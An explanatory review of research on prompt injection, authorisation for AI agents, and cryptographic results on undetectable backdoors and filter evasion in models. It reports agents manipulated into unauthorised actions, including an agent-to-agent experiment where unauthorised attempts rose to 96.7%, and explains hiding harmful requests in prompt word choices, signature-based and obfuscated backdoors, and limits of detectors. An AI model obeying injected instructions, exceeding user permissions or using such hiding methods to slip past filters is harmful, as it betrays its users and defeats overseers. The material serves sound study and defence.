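What the user authorised can determine whether a successful injection did any damage. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger writes about something else but includes an injection that makes the agent send the calendar. Under the paper's definition this is not a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same calendar. If the agent also has access to a private reset code, and a different injection makes it send the code,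 that is a leak. The agent exceeds its task in both cases, so an operator who wants it to do only what Alice allowed would object to both, while an operator who cares only about secrets would object only to the second.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, another 2026 paper, goes further and treats injection as a way to bypass authorisation. An outsider who can't use the user's permissions directly gets the agent to use them on the outsider's behalf. According to the paper, filtering malicious text without limiting what the agent may do doesn't fix the underlying problem.

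*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) objects to merging the two problems. Even if nobody could trick an agent, its owner would still have to decide which data it may read and whose permissions it has when it works for another agent. An attacker could also manipulate an agent whose permissions were set perfectly. The refund case supports this objection, because the agent was allowed to issue refunds and used the right tool, and only the amount was wrong.

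Backdoor triggers and adversarial triggers fit this view less well, because neither works by making an action seem authorised. Checking who had authority over a decision wouldn't identify them as attacks, although it might still stop the harmful action that followed.

### Why one of two errors is unavoidable

Sometimes an assistant has no means of telling a true claim from a false one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that it then faces a trade-off between security and usefulness that no policy can remove. Their Theorem A.1 compares two possible states of the world. For the travel refund, they could be:

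- w⁺, in which the head of department approved the refund, so paying it is appropriate;
- w⁻, in which an attacker invented the approval, so paying it is wrong.

Let O(w) be everything the assistant observes in state w before it decides, including the messages, its memory and the results of any checks. The theorem covers pairs of states that look identical to the assistant:

O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

The assistant's policy may involve chance, but it can depend only on what the assistant observes. It therefore gives the same probability of paying in both states. Call that probability p. In w⁻ the assistant wrongly pays with probability p, and in w⁺ it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p. The two error probabilities add up to

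p + (1 − p) = 1.

The probabilities of the two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An assistant that always pays is always wrong in w⁻, and one that never pays is always wrong in w⁺. One that decides by tossing a coin is wrong half the time in each state. A more intelligent model would do no better on this pair, because its observations don't distinguish the two states.

The same arithmetic applies to the "cf" backdoor. A detector that reads only the prompt has equal detection and false positive rates on questions containing "cf".

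The theorem depends on the assumption that the two states look identical. The attacker must be able to create the deceptive state by changing only what they control, without contradicting anything the assistant has verified. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that such a pair exists in every deployment. They add a corollary, also conditional, that the trade-off remains if at least one pair remains under every set of checks available to the assistant.

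They argue but do not prove that such pairs will be common, because an attacker can invent an open-ended range of claims while each method of checking covers only some of them. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, suggesting that an adversary can "always construct a context" in which a blocked action appears legitimate. The theorem supports this only where the assistant can't check the claims that matter.

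Verification can remove the problem for a particular pair. If the assistant can look up refund approvals in a record that the attacker can't alter, it can tell the two states apart and the theorem doesn't apply. But the check has to cover the right fact. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three questions that are easily confused: who sent a message, what evidence supports it, and whether the user has permitted the action. Proof that Olivia wrote the contract email wouldn't show that she may decide what somebody else's assistant sends.

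Boots describes an experiment in which an AI agent agreed to help with a limited task, and another agent then asked it to do something its user hadn't authorised. When the second agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason, the rate at which the first agent tried to take an unauthorised action rose from 43.3% to 96.7%, although the user's permissions hadn't changed. The experiment used one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

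Asking the user is often the simplest check. The system prompt in the contract experiment ruled that out, which made the choice harder than it needs to be in a real office. But an assistant that asked about every email would save its user little time.

The theorem also doesn't mean that an assistant will get half of its decisions wrong. Suppose that a share q of the refund requests that look alike are false. Let A be the cost of paying a false one and B the cost of refusing a genuine one. The average cost per request is

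q·p·A + (1 − q)·(1 − p)·B.

This is linear in p, so the cheapest policy is either always to pay or always to refuse. Paying is cheaper when q is less than B/(A + B). If a false refund costs $400 and refusing a genuine one wastes $5 of somebody's time, the assistant should pay as long as fewer than about 1.2% of these requests are false. For a $100,000 transfer with the same $5 cost of refusing, the limit is about one in 20,000. These limits assume that q stays fixed, but attackers who learned that an assistant always paid would send it more false requests.

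## The view that for some models no fast filter can exist

An assistant may misjudge a refund request because it can't find out whether anyone approved the refund. A filter can also fail when the prompt contains all the evidence, if extracting it takes more computing time than the filter has. An encrypted message, for example, contains everything in the original but looks like random noise to a reader without the key. Since 2022, several groups have used cryptography to prove that whole classes of detector cannot catch some attacks on models.

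Each proof depends on what the detector may see and how long it may run. If a detector has detection rate d and false positive rate f, the difference |d − f| measures how much better it does than guessing. Two kinds of prompt are computationally indistinguishable if

|d − f| ≤ δ

for every detector within a stated limit on running time, where δ is tiny. A detector that caught 60% of the poisoned prompts would then flag about 60% of the benign ones too. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the AUROC could be at most 0.5 + δ. The usual limit is polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Cryptographers generally treat anything slower as infeasible.

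### Time-lock puzzles

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim about filters. It describes a company that runs a powerful model it doesn't trust and puts a filter in front of it. The company can send the model as many queries as it likes while developing the filter. Once in use, the filter receives only the prompt and must let nearly all innocent prompts through. Without that last condition, a filter could trivially succeed by rejecting everything.

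The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 to keep a message unreadable until a later time. The sender can make a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing time, and adding more computers doesn't speed it up.

To make a puzzle, the sender picks two large prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a random number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

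s = r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without the primes, the only known method is to start with r and square it t times in a row, taking the remainder each time. Every step needs the result of the one before, so the work can't be shared out. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and then s = r^e mod n.

Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves little work here, but if t were a billion and n had 600 digits, the solver would need a billion squarings and the sender only a few thousand multiplications.

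Nobody has proved that the solver has no faster method, although decades of experience with this kind of arithmetic suggest that none exists. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes and break the puzzle. Researchers have since built time-lock puzzles on a different problem and expect these puzzles to resist quantum computers.

### Hiding a request in random choices

Ball and colleagues start with an ordinary language model M and a program G that writes varied, innocent prompts. In Theorem 1, they state that somebody could build an altered model M′ and an attacker's program G′ whose prompts make M′ produce harmful answers, yet no filter much faster than M′ can tell the prompts written by G′ from those written by G.

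The proof uses the many random choices that a program like G makes as it writes, such as which of several likely words to use next. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. The result looks like a string of random digits, and G′ uses those digits wherever G would have used real random ones. The finished prompt, which might be a question about gardening, reads like any other prompt from G because its words follow almost exactly the same probabilities. M′ recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

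Perplexity doesn't help detect such a prompt, because its wording is exactly as predictable as a benign prompt's. A classifier trained on a million examples would do no better. The two prompts differ only in their hidden digits, and a filter has to solve the puzzle to see that the poisoned prompt's digits aren't random.

The full version of the theorem makes three promises, which become stronger as a security parameter λ, roughly the size of the numbers in the puzzle, increases:

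- M′ answers a hidden request almost as M would answer the same request in plain words.
- M′ and M answer innocent prompts identically, apart from a small share of them.
- A filter whose running time is far below t^ε, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1, does hardly better than guessing.

The last of these defines "much faster". If ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. The true constant may be close to 1, since nobody knows how to solve the puzzle in much less than t steps, but the theorem doesn't give its value. A filter that takes half as long as the model may therefore fall outside the theorem. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem, reporting that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model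 will always have vulnerabilities.

The theorem also covers only short hidden requests, whose length grows only with the logarithm of λ. M′ recognises a request by checking it against a list of harmful ones that it already holds, so the hidden text would be more like an index into that list than a paragraph of instructions. The informal statement refers to time-lock puzzles in general, but the proof works only for the repeated-squaring kind. Ball and colleagues leave open whether it extends to others.

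M′ contains no secret, so the filter fails only because it lacks time. Even a filter whose developer had the complete code of M′ would fail if it had to decide quickly. But an inspector who read that code before anyone used the model could find the part that solves puzzles and refuse to install M′.

### Models that hold a key

A filter with more time would still fail if the model had a secret that the filter lacked. In Theorem 2, Ball and colleagues replace the puzzle with ordinary encryption and let the attacker and the model share a secret key. The attacker again hides the encrypted request in the random choices behind an innocent-looking prompt, and the model uses the key to read it. If there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), every polynomial-time filter does essentially no better than guessing, even if it runs for much longer than the model.

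The argument doesn't need that assumption for a single hidden request. If the attacker encrypts the request with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, even unlimited computing time wouldn't help the filter.

Theorem 3 removes the need for a shared secret. The model has a private key, and everyone, including the filter's developer, knows the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to hide a request that only the model can read. Again, every polynomial-time filter fails if public-key encryption is secure.

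Decryption takes little work, so these models need not be any slower than ordinary ones. They also allow longer hidden requests than the puzzle does.

Such a model is in effect backdoored, though Ball and colleagues describe it as collaborating with malicious users. Somebody had to build in the key and the decryption routine, which stay inactive until a prompt with a valid hidden message arrives. That makes it a supply-chain attack, and a company that trains its own model honestly has much less reason to fear it. Extra computing time, the remedy for the puzzle, is useless here, but a filter that somehow obtained the model's private key could decrypt and block every hidden request.

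### A backdoor that checks signatures

In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank has bought a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The bank instead wants to know, before any triggered application arrives, whether the classifier has a backdoor at all.

The construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which its owner can use to sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the signing key, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

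The dishonest company treats each application as three pieces of data: the ordinary details w, one digit y, and some further digits σ that might be a signature. It then builds the verification step into the classifier h. The backdoored classifier h̃ works like this:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y;

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

To control the decision on an application, the company sets y to 0 to get the answer +1, or to 1 to get −1, signs the result and writes the signature into σ. For this, it can use digits that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Random digits will practically never form a valid signature, so the classifier is as accurate as before.

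Goldwasser and colleagues define two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no polynomial-time auditor can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one by queries alone. It is white-box undetectable if no such auditor can do so even with a complete description of the classifier, including its weights.

The signature backdoor meets the first standard, because an auditor who found an input on which h̃ and h differ would have forged a signature. This holds even if the auditor can read the code, but the code may still reveal a signature check, which a loan classifier would not normally contain.

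The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs hardly helps an attacker produce a new adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two attackers who both have the backdoored classifier, one of whom can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as it likes. That attacker must be hardly more likely than the other to succeed. The comparison is necessary because the classifier may have natural weaknesses that either attacker could find.

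Even if a backdoor is undetectable in the black-box sense, someone who has looked inside the classifier can easily recognise every use of it. The classifier has to contain the verification key to check signatures, so anyone who found that key could run the same check on every application. The check would detect triggered inputs quickly and almost perfectly, although the key wouldn't let them create a triggered input.

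Black-box undetectability also applies only to auditors who have to come up with their own inputs. A detector that screens applications as they arrive will eventually receive a triggered one. In the basic construction, changing any signed detail invalidates the signature, and the classifier returns to its normal answer. If the backdoor had reversed the decision, a detector that alters the input and compares the outputs could detect the change. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a version in which the signature survives small changes.

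### Obfuscation and language models

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability only for two simple kinds of network, and those backdoors are replicable. They left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues showed in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) that backdoors can be undetectable if suppliers obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The version they use, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

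| Construction | Which models it covers | What the auditor may see | Can others reuse the backdoor after seeing examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers to queries | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, tampered random numbers | Two simple kinds of network | The whole model | Yes |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network, if the supplier obfuscates it | The whole model | No |

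An honest supplier might well obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or personal information in the training data, so a buyer can't treat obfuscation as proof of bad intent. But the theorem compares obfuscated models with and without backdoors. It doesn't cover a model released with its original trained weights, and a cautious buyer could insist on one.

Kalavasis and colleagues also extended the idea to language models. A loan application has spare digits that can hold a signature. A sentence has none, and changing a few letters at random would be obvious, so they assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a message in text that still looks ordinary. Ball and colleagues drew on similar earlier work for their method of hiding requests in word choices. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and suggest practical versions for future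 research.

### When the defender holds the model and the trigger

A defender who has both the full model and the suspicious input is much better placed than the bank. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, examined this case as a game. Their functions give each input a label of 0 or 1, and the attacker and defender agree in advance on a class of functions, such as all decision trees below a certain size. A round goes like this:

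1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean function f from the class and a distribution D of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x* but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

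Here ε is a limit on how often the backdoor may activate, and is unrelated to the ε in the filter theorem.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, the attacker could pick a "clean" function that was peculiar at x* and a "backdoored" one with the same peculiarity somewhere else. The defender would see a function with one odd point in either case and could only guess.

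With unlimited computing time, the defender's prospects depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. If this number is V, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(V·ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/V. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch, because the attacker has to find a function in the class that differs from f almost nowhere except at the trigger, and such a function tends to be strange.

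The defender can win by relearning the function. It labels a random sample of ordinary inputs with the function it received, predicts the answer on the suspicious input from those examples alone, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer, the defender calls the input a trigger. With V = 100 and ε = one in a million, each sample in Christiano and colleagues' proof can contain about 200,000 inputs. At least four in five such samples will include no input that the backdoor affects, and with enough repetitions the defender wins about 99.85% of the time.

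In general, this method takes exponential time. It becomes practical for classes that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues built an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, which shows that the reverse is false.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch. When all inputs are equally likely, a branch with 30 questions receives about one input in a billion, so in a tree with 1,000 branches, fewer than one ordinary input in a million reaches a branch that long. A rare trigger usually does reach one, so the defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if it lands on an unusually long branch.

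Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. They hope to find other mechanistic defences, but give an example in which an obvious one fails. In the example, a backdoored logical formula differs from the original on only one input. At every internal step of the backdoored formula, each possible combination of incoming values occurs on at least an eighth of all inputs, so a defender who checks each step separately for unusual activity would find none.

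Christiano and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can detect a backdoor trigger noticeably better than guessing when the class of possible models contains all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored version gives the opposite answer at the trigger input x*, and the obfuscation hides this special case. Because the original answers look random, the defender cannot predict the correct answer at x* to check whether it was changed.

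A defender with unlimited computing time would nearly always win this same game. The backdoor affects only one input out of 2ⁿ, far fewer than one in V, so the defender could expose it by relearning the function. Computing time is the only obstacle, and knowing how the attacker made the model would also remove that obstacle, because a defender with the original key could compute the right answer at x* and compare it with the model's output.

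Real backdoors differ somewhat from those in the game. An attacker who trains a model to respond to "cf" chooses the trigger, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like cryptographic obfuscation. But Christiano and colleagues think a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers find it so hard to work out what a neural network is doing.

### Detecting adversarial examples

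Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly, which researchers have struggled to do for years. The results on adversarial examples don't show that detection is impossible.

A robust classifier gives the right label even after an attacker has altered the input by up to some distance. A robust detector has an easier job, because it may either give the right label or reject the altered input, as long as it accepts and correctly labels the original. Many researchers had assumed that this would be much easier to build. Tramèr showed how to turn any detector that is robust up to distance ε into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

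1. Run the detector on the altered input x̂. If it accepts x̂, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search every input within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search always succeeds when the detector is robust on the original input x, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other input x′ first, but the distances add up to

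d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and the detector never accepts an input this close to x with the wrong label. The label must therefore be right. A similar argument turns a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust up to ε.

Tramèr used this to check the claims made for 14 published detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy on a standard set of small photographs at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier achieved only 30% at that distance. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke several of the detectors.

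The argument is limited by the search in step 2, which is generally intractable for a neural network. A fast detector could exist even if no fast robust classifier does, so the theorem can't disprove a claim about a detector. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make a classifier more robust, and that robustness seems to be limited by a lack of training data. Building even a slow robust classifier would therefore be a major breakthrough, and the detectors' developers never claimed to have made one.

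Some evidence for this comes from defences with a mathematical guarantee. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was guaranteed to be 39% accurate. That implies a slow detector with the same accuracy against changes of up to 8/255, where a fast detector built by other researchers achieved 37%.

Tramèr's tests all used images, but the proof works for any measure of distance that satisfies the inequality above, including the number of single-word edits that turn one text into another. A detector that protected a film-review classifier against any 20 edits would imply that there is a slow classifier that withstands any ten. The proof is relevant to short adversarial triggers but has little bearing on prompt injection, because an injection can be as long as the attacker likes and may change the task as well as the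 answer.

### What the theorems cover

The theorems give detectors very different powers:

| Result | What the detector may see | How long it may run | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, Theorem 1 | The prompt | Much less than the model | It can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones |
| Ball and colleagues, Theorem 2 | The prompt, but not the shared key | Polynomial time | The same |
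| Ball and colleagues, Theorem 3 | The prompt and the public key | Polynomial time | The same |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The model's answers to queries | Polynomial time | It can't tell whether the model has a backdoor |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The whole obfuscated model | Polynomial time | The same |
| Christiano and colleagues, general circuits | The whole model and one input | Polynomial time | It can't tell whether the input is the trigger |
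| Christiano and colleagues, simpler classes | The whole model and one input | Unlimited, or polynomial if the class is easy to learn | It succeeds if the backdoor is rare enough |
| Tramèr | The input | No limit | Success implies a robust but possibly slow classifier |

Ball and colleagues concede that the model in Theorem 1 may be contrived. Developers have no ordinary reason to build a chatbot that reads hidden digits in people's choice of words. They reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft on Ethereum, a platform for running financial programs, in which an attacker stole over $60 million by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

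Ball and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models misbehaved during training but behaved well in use. These support the general worry that a model can hide what it will do, but they don't show a model decoding secret messages. They also don't show a model behaving well in training and misbehaving in use, though Ball and colleagues say this is easy to imagine.

The Ethereum comparison is only partly convincing, because the Ethereum flaw was in software that people were already using, whereas M′ exists only if somebody builds it. Still, according to Quanta Magazine, researchers reported in October 2025 that the gap in computing power between filters and models also matters in deployed systems.

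The theorems are also about the worst case. Under Theorem 1, any ordinary model has an altered version that no fast filter can protect. The theorem doesn't establish that the ordinary model has this weakness, or that attackers could find prompts for it that no fast filter would catch. Greg Gluch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the group had started by asking whether anyone could align language models "externally without understanding how they work inside", and that the answer was a resounding no. This is right if aligning means guaranteeing safety for every possible model. A company that wants to stop most attacks on one particular model needs much less, and PromptShield's detection rates are compatible with every theorem in the table.

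Theorem 1 does not apply to a filter as strong as the model, because such a filter has time to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues reply that a company with such a filter could train a trustworthy model of the same power and stop using the untrusted one. Otherwise, they say, the company would have to find a way to align the filter. They make the same point against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to guard powerful AI agents with a trustworthy "Scientist AI". That proposal accepts that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it guards, so Ball and colleagues question why anyone would still use the untrusted system.

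This reply mistakes running time for intelligence. A program that only recovers the hidden digits and squares numbers would need about as long as M′ to check a prompt, but it couldn't write a letter or answer a question, so it couldn't replace the model, and it would have no values to align. The real objections are that the defender would have to know which method of hiding to look for, and that checking every innocent prompt might double the cost of running the system.

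Another possible defence is to rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. A hidden request depends on the exact choice of words, so a paraphrase would probably destroy it. Ball and colleagues connected this defence to watermarks, which are hidden patterns that show which model wrote a text. By their Theorem 5, a filter fails if some suitable watermark survives every edit the filter can make. The theorem does not cover heavier rewriting, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet make watermarks that provably survive everything an adversary might do to a text.

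A company can also filter the model's output. M′ answers a hidden request in plain language, so if the answer is obviously dangerous, an output filter can block it without solving any puzzle. Theorem 4 describes a case in which output filters also fail, even when they run for longer than the model, but in that case the harm itself is hidden. The proof uses a test for harm that solves a time-lock puzzle inside the answer, and neither the model nor the filter has access to this test. Ball and colleagues say the test represents nature, or what happens when somebody acts on the answer. Their more realistic example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. An email assistant that tries to send a user's files to a stranger is much easier to catch, because the filter can see the recipient and the attachments.

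## Whether a trigger differs from an ordinary feature

A classifier learns by finding cues that go with each label. Gu and colleagues' street-sign classifier learned to link a sticker with speed limits the same way it learned to read the numbers on the signs. The sticker is a backdoor trigger because an attacker put it in the training data. If a trigger differs from other cues only in that history, a detector without access to the history can't tell them apart.

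Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that triggers are indistinguishable from features already in the data unless a defender assumes something about the data or the attack. In their experiments, they look for poisoned images in training data, but the same problem arises when a detector has to decide whether a suspicious word in a prompt is a trigger.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

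Many defences treat poisoned training examples as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, where most of the data follow a distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. Those methods depend on knowing something about the distribution, for example that it is roughly bell-shaped, and nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing any labels. A model trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Anyone who checked the altered pictures would have found them correctly labelled, because they still showed cats.

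Their second example involves no tampering. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model choose that label. Earlier researchers had found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

The hat is the better example of a trigger because hats indicate cats only in that one training set, whereas a picture with a tennis ball in it does contain a tennis ball, and antlers are decent evidence of a deer. Somebody who knows about hats could call the association a mistake without knowing that anyone had planted it, but they would be relying on knowledge of the world, which is the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues say a detector needs.

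Language models also pick up triggers by accident. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines "natural backdoors" in models of computer code, which come from chance correlations in clean training data. The researchers looked for them by trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that would act as a trigger. This method can find a cue that controls a model, but it can't show whether somebody put it there. A US intelligence research programme on backdoors also found that models often develop such weaknesses by themselves, for instance by associating cows with grass. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, this makes it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one.

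### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues divide the assumptions behind existing defences into four groups:

| Assumption | How a defence uses it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the model | It searches the model's internal representations for outliers | An attacker who knows this can make examples that blend in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | It searches for changes of that form | The attacker uses another form, such as a hat |
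| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | It removes examples that don't fit with the rest | Correctly labelled poisoned examples may help |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | It combines models trained on separate parts of the data, so that a few poisoned examples can't change the result | Many useful features are rare, so accuracy suffers unless the guarantee covers very few poisoned examples |

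Detectors that examine prompts rely on similar assumptions. ONION works only if the trigger reads oddly, and UniGuardian works only if the trigger stops working when a few words are hidden.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, because an attacker can usually poison only a few examples and so needs each one to have a large effect.

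They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. To measure a feature's strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with the feature, for models that saw exactly k other examples with it. The output is the model's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is then

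s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. Another photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Another picture with sky in it makes little difference.

If there are p poisoned examples, g(0) should be low, because the trigger shouldn't work on a model that never saw it. A successful attack makes g(p) high. The strengths add up to the whole increase,

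s(0) + s(1) + … + s(p − 1) = g(p) − g(0),

so an effective trigger must be strong for at least some values of k.

The formal assumption is stricter, because the trigger must be stronger than every other feature that occurs in equally many examples at one particular k, the number of poisoned examples in a typical random subset. A successful attack doesn't guarantee this, and the assumption failed in one of the eight tests. In that test, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images and each model trained on half of the data. With that many poisoned examples, the models had already learned the trigger, and more examples added nothing. Strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in the other seven tests. Training on 30% of the data instead raised it to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images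 were poisoned, but a real defender wouldn't know that.

Nobody can check every possible feature, so the detector instead approximates a model's output on one example as a sum of contributions from the training examples. It estimates these contributions by training 100,000 models. It then searches for groups of training examples that contribute strongly to the model's outputs on one another, scores each example by how often it appears in such groups, and removes those with the highest scores. In most of the tests, it removed 10% of the training set.

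The scores had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. Before the removal, the eight attacks succeeded between 16% and 99% of the time. In models trained on the remaining data, they succeeded between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The best rival method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better against six of the attacks. But it left success rates of 10% and 26% for the other two, which used correctly labelled images, probably because it assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help with clean ones.

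When 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of the images the method removed were clean. Each small image classifier took about 40 seconds to train, so one experiment took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors, but training a large language model 100,000 times is not feasible.

A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the detector would remove examples containing it too. The detector finds influential features but doesn't establish whether anyone planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the planted one instead.

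### Adversarial examples that use real patterns

Two of the same researchers had earlier made a related argument about adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) claims that many adversarial changes exploit patterns that predict the right answer but are too faint for people to notice.

In their framework, a feature f turns an input x into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

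E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is also robust if it still goes with the label after the worst small change δ that an attacker may make:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier will rely on useful but non-robust features as readily as on an animal's ears or tail.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture slightly so that a standard classifier got it wrong, then replaced the label with the classifier's wrong answer. A dog picture that the classifier now took for a cat got the label "cat", so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing about real cats.

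On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new classifier got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. The second result is more surprising, because everything a person could see in the pictures consistently indicated the wrong answer.

Other researchers questioned how much this proves. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. The version with fixed wrong labels avoids this problem. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered inputs that were all mislabelled, and it still worked on real data. He argued that the original result is a special case of learning from a model's errors. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this fits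 their account. For example, a model that mistakes green pictures for frogs can still pass on the useful association between green and frogs to a model trained on its errors.

Nakkiran (2019) raised the main objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran looked for changes that fooled one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial changes fooled the fresh classifier 52.1% of the time. A classifier trained in the same way on pictures with these changes and fixed wrong labels got only 2.5% of real pictures right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary adversarial examples. Nakkiran concluded that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs "depends on how you find them".

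In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers agreed that some adversarial examples are bugs. They had meant only that fixing those bugs would not remove all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a real feature should also help a model learn good general representations of images.

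In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure the difference. They run four other models, trained in the same way, on the original and altered pictures, and measure how much the models' average answer changes. They divide this by the typical difference in answers between clean pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the other models also treat the altered picture as a different kind of object, and a result near 0 means that the change exploits a bug in one model. Small changes often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly used real patterns, and they think there is probably a continuum between the two.

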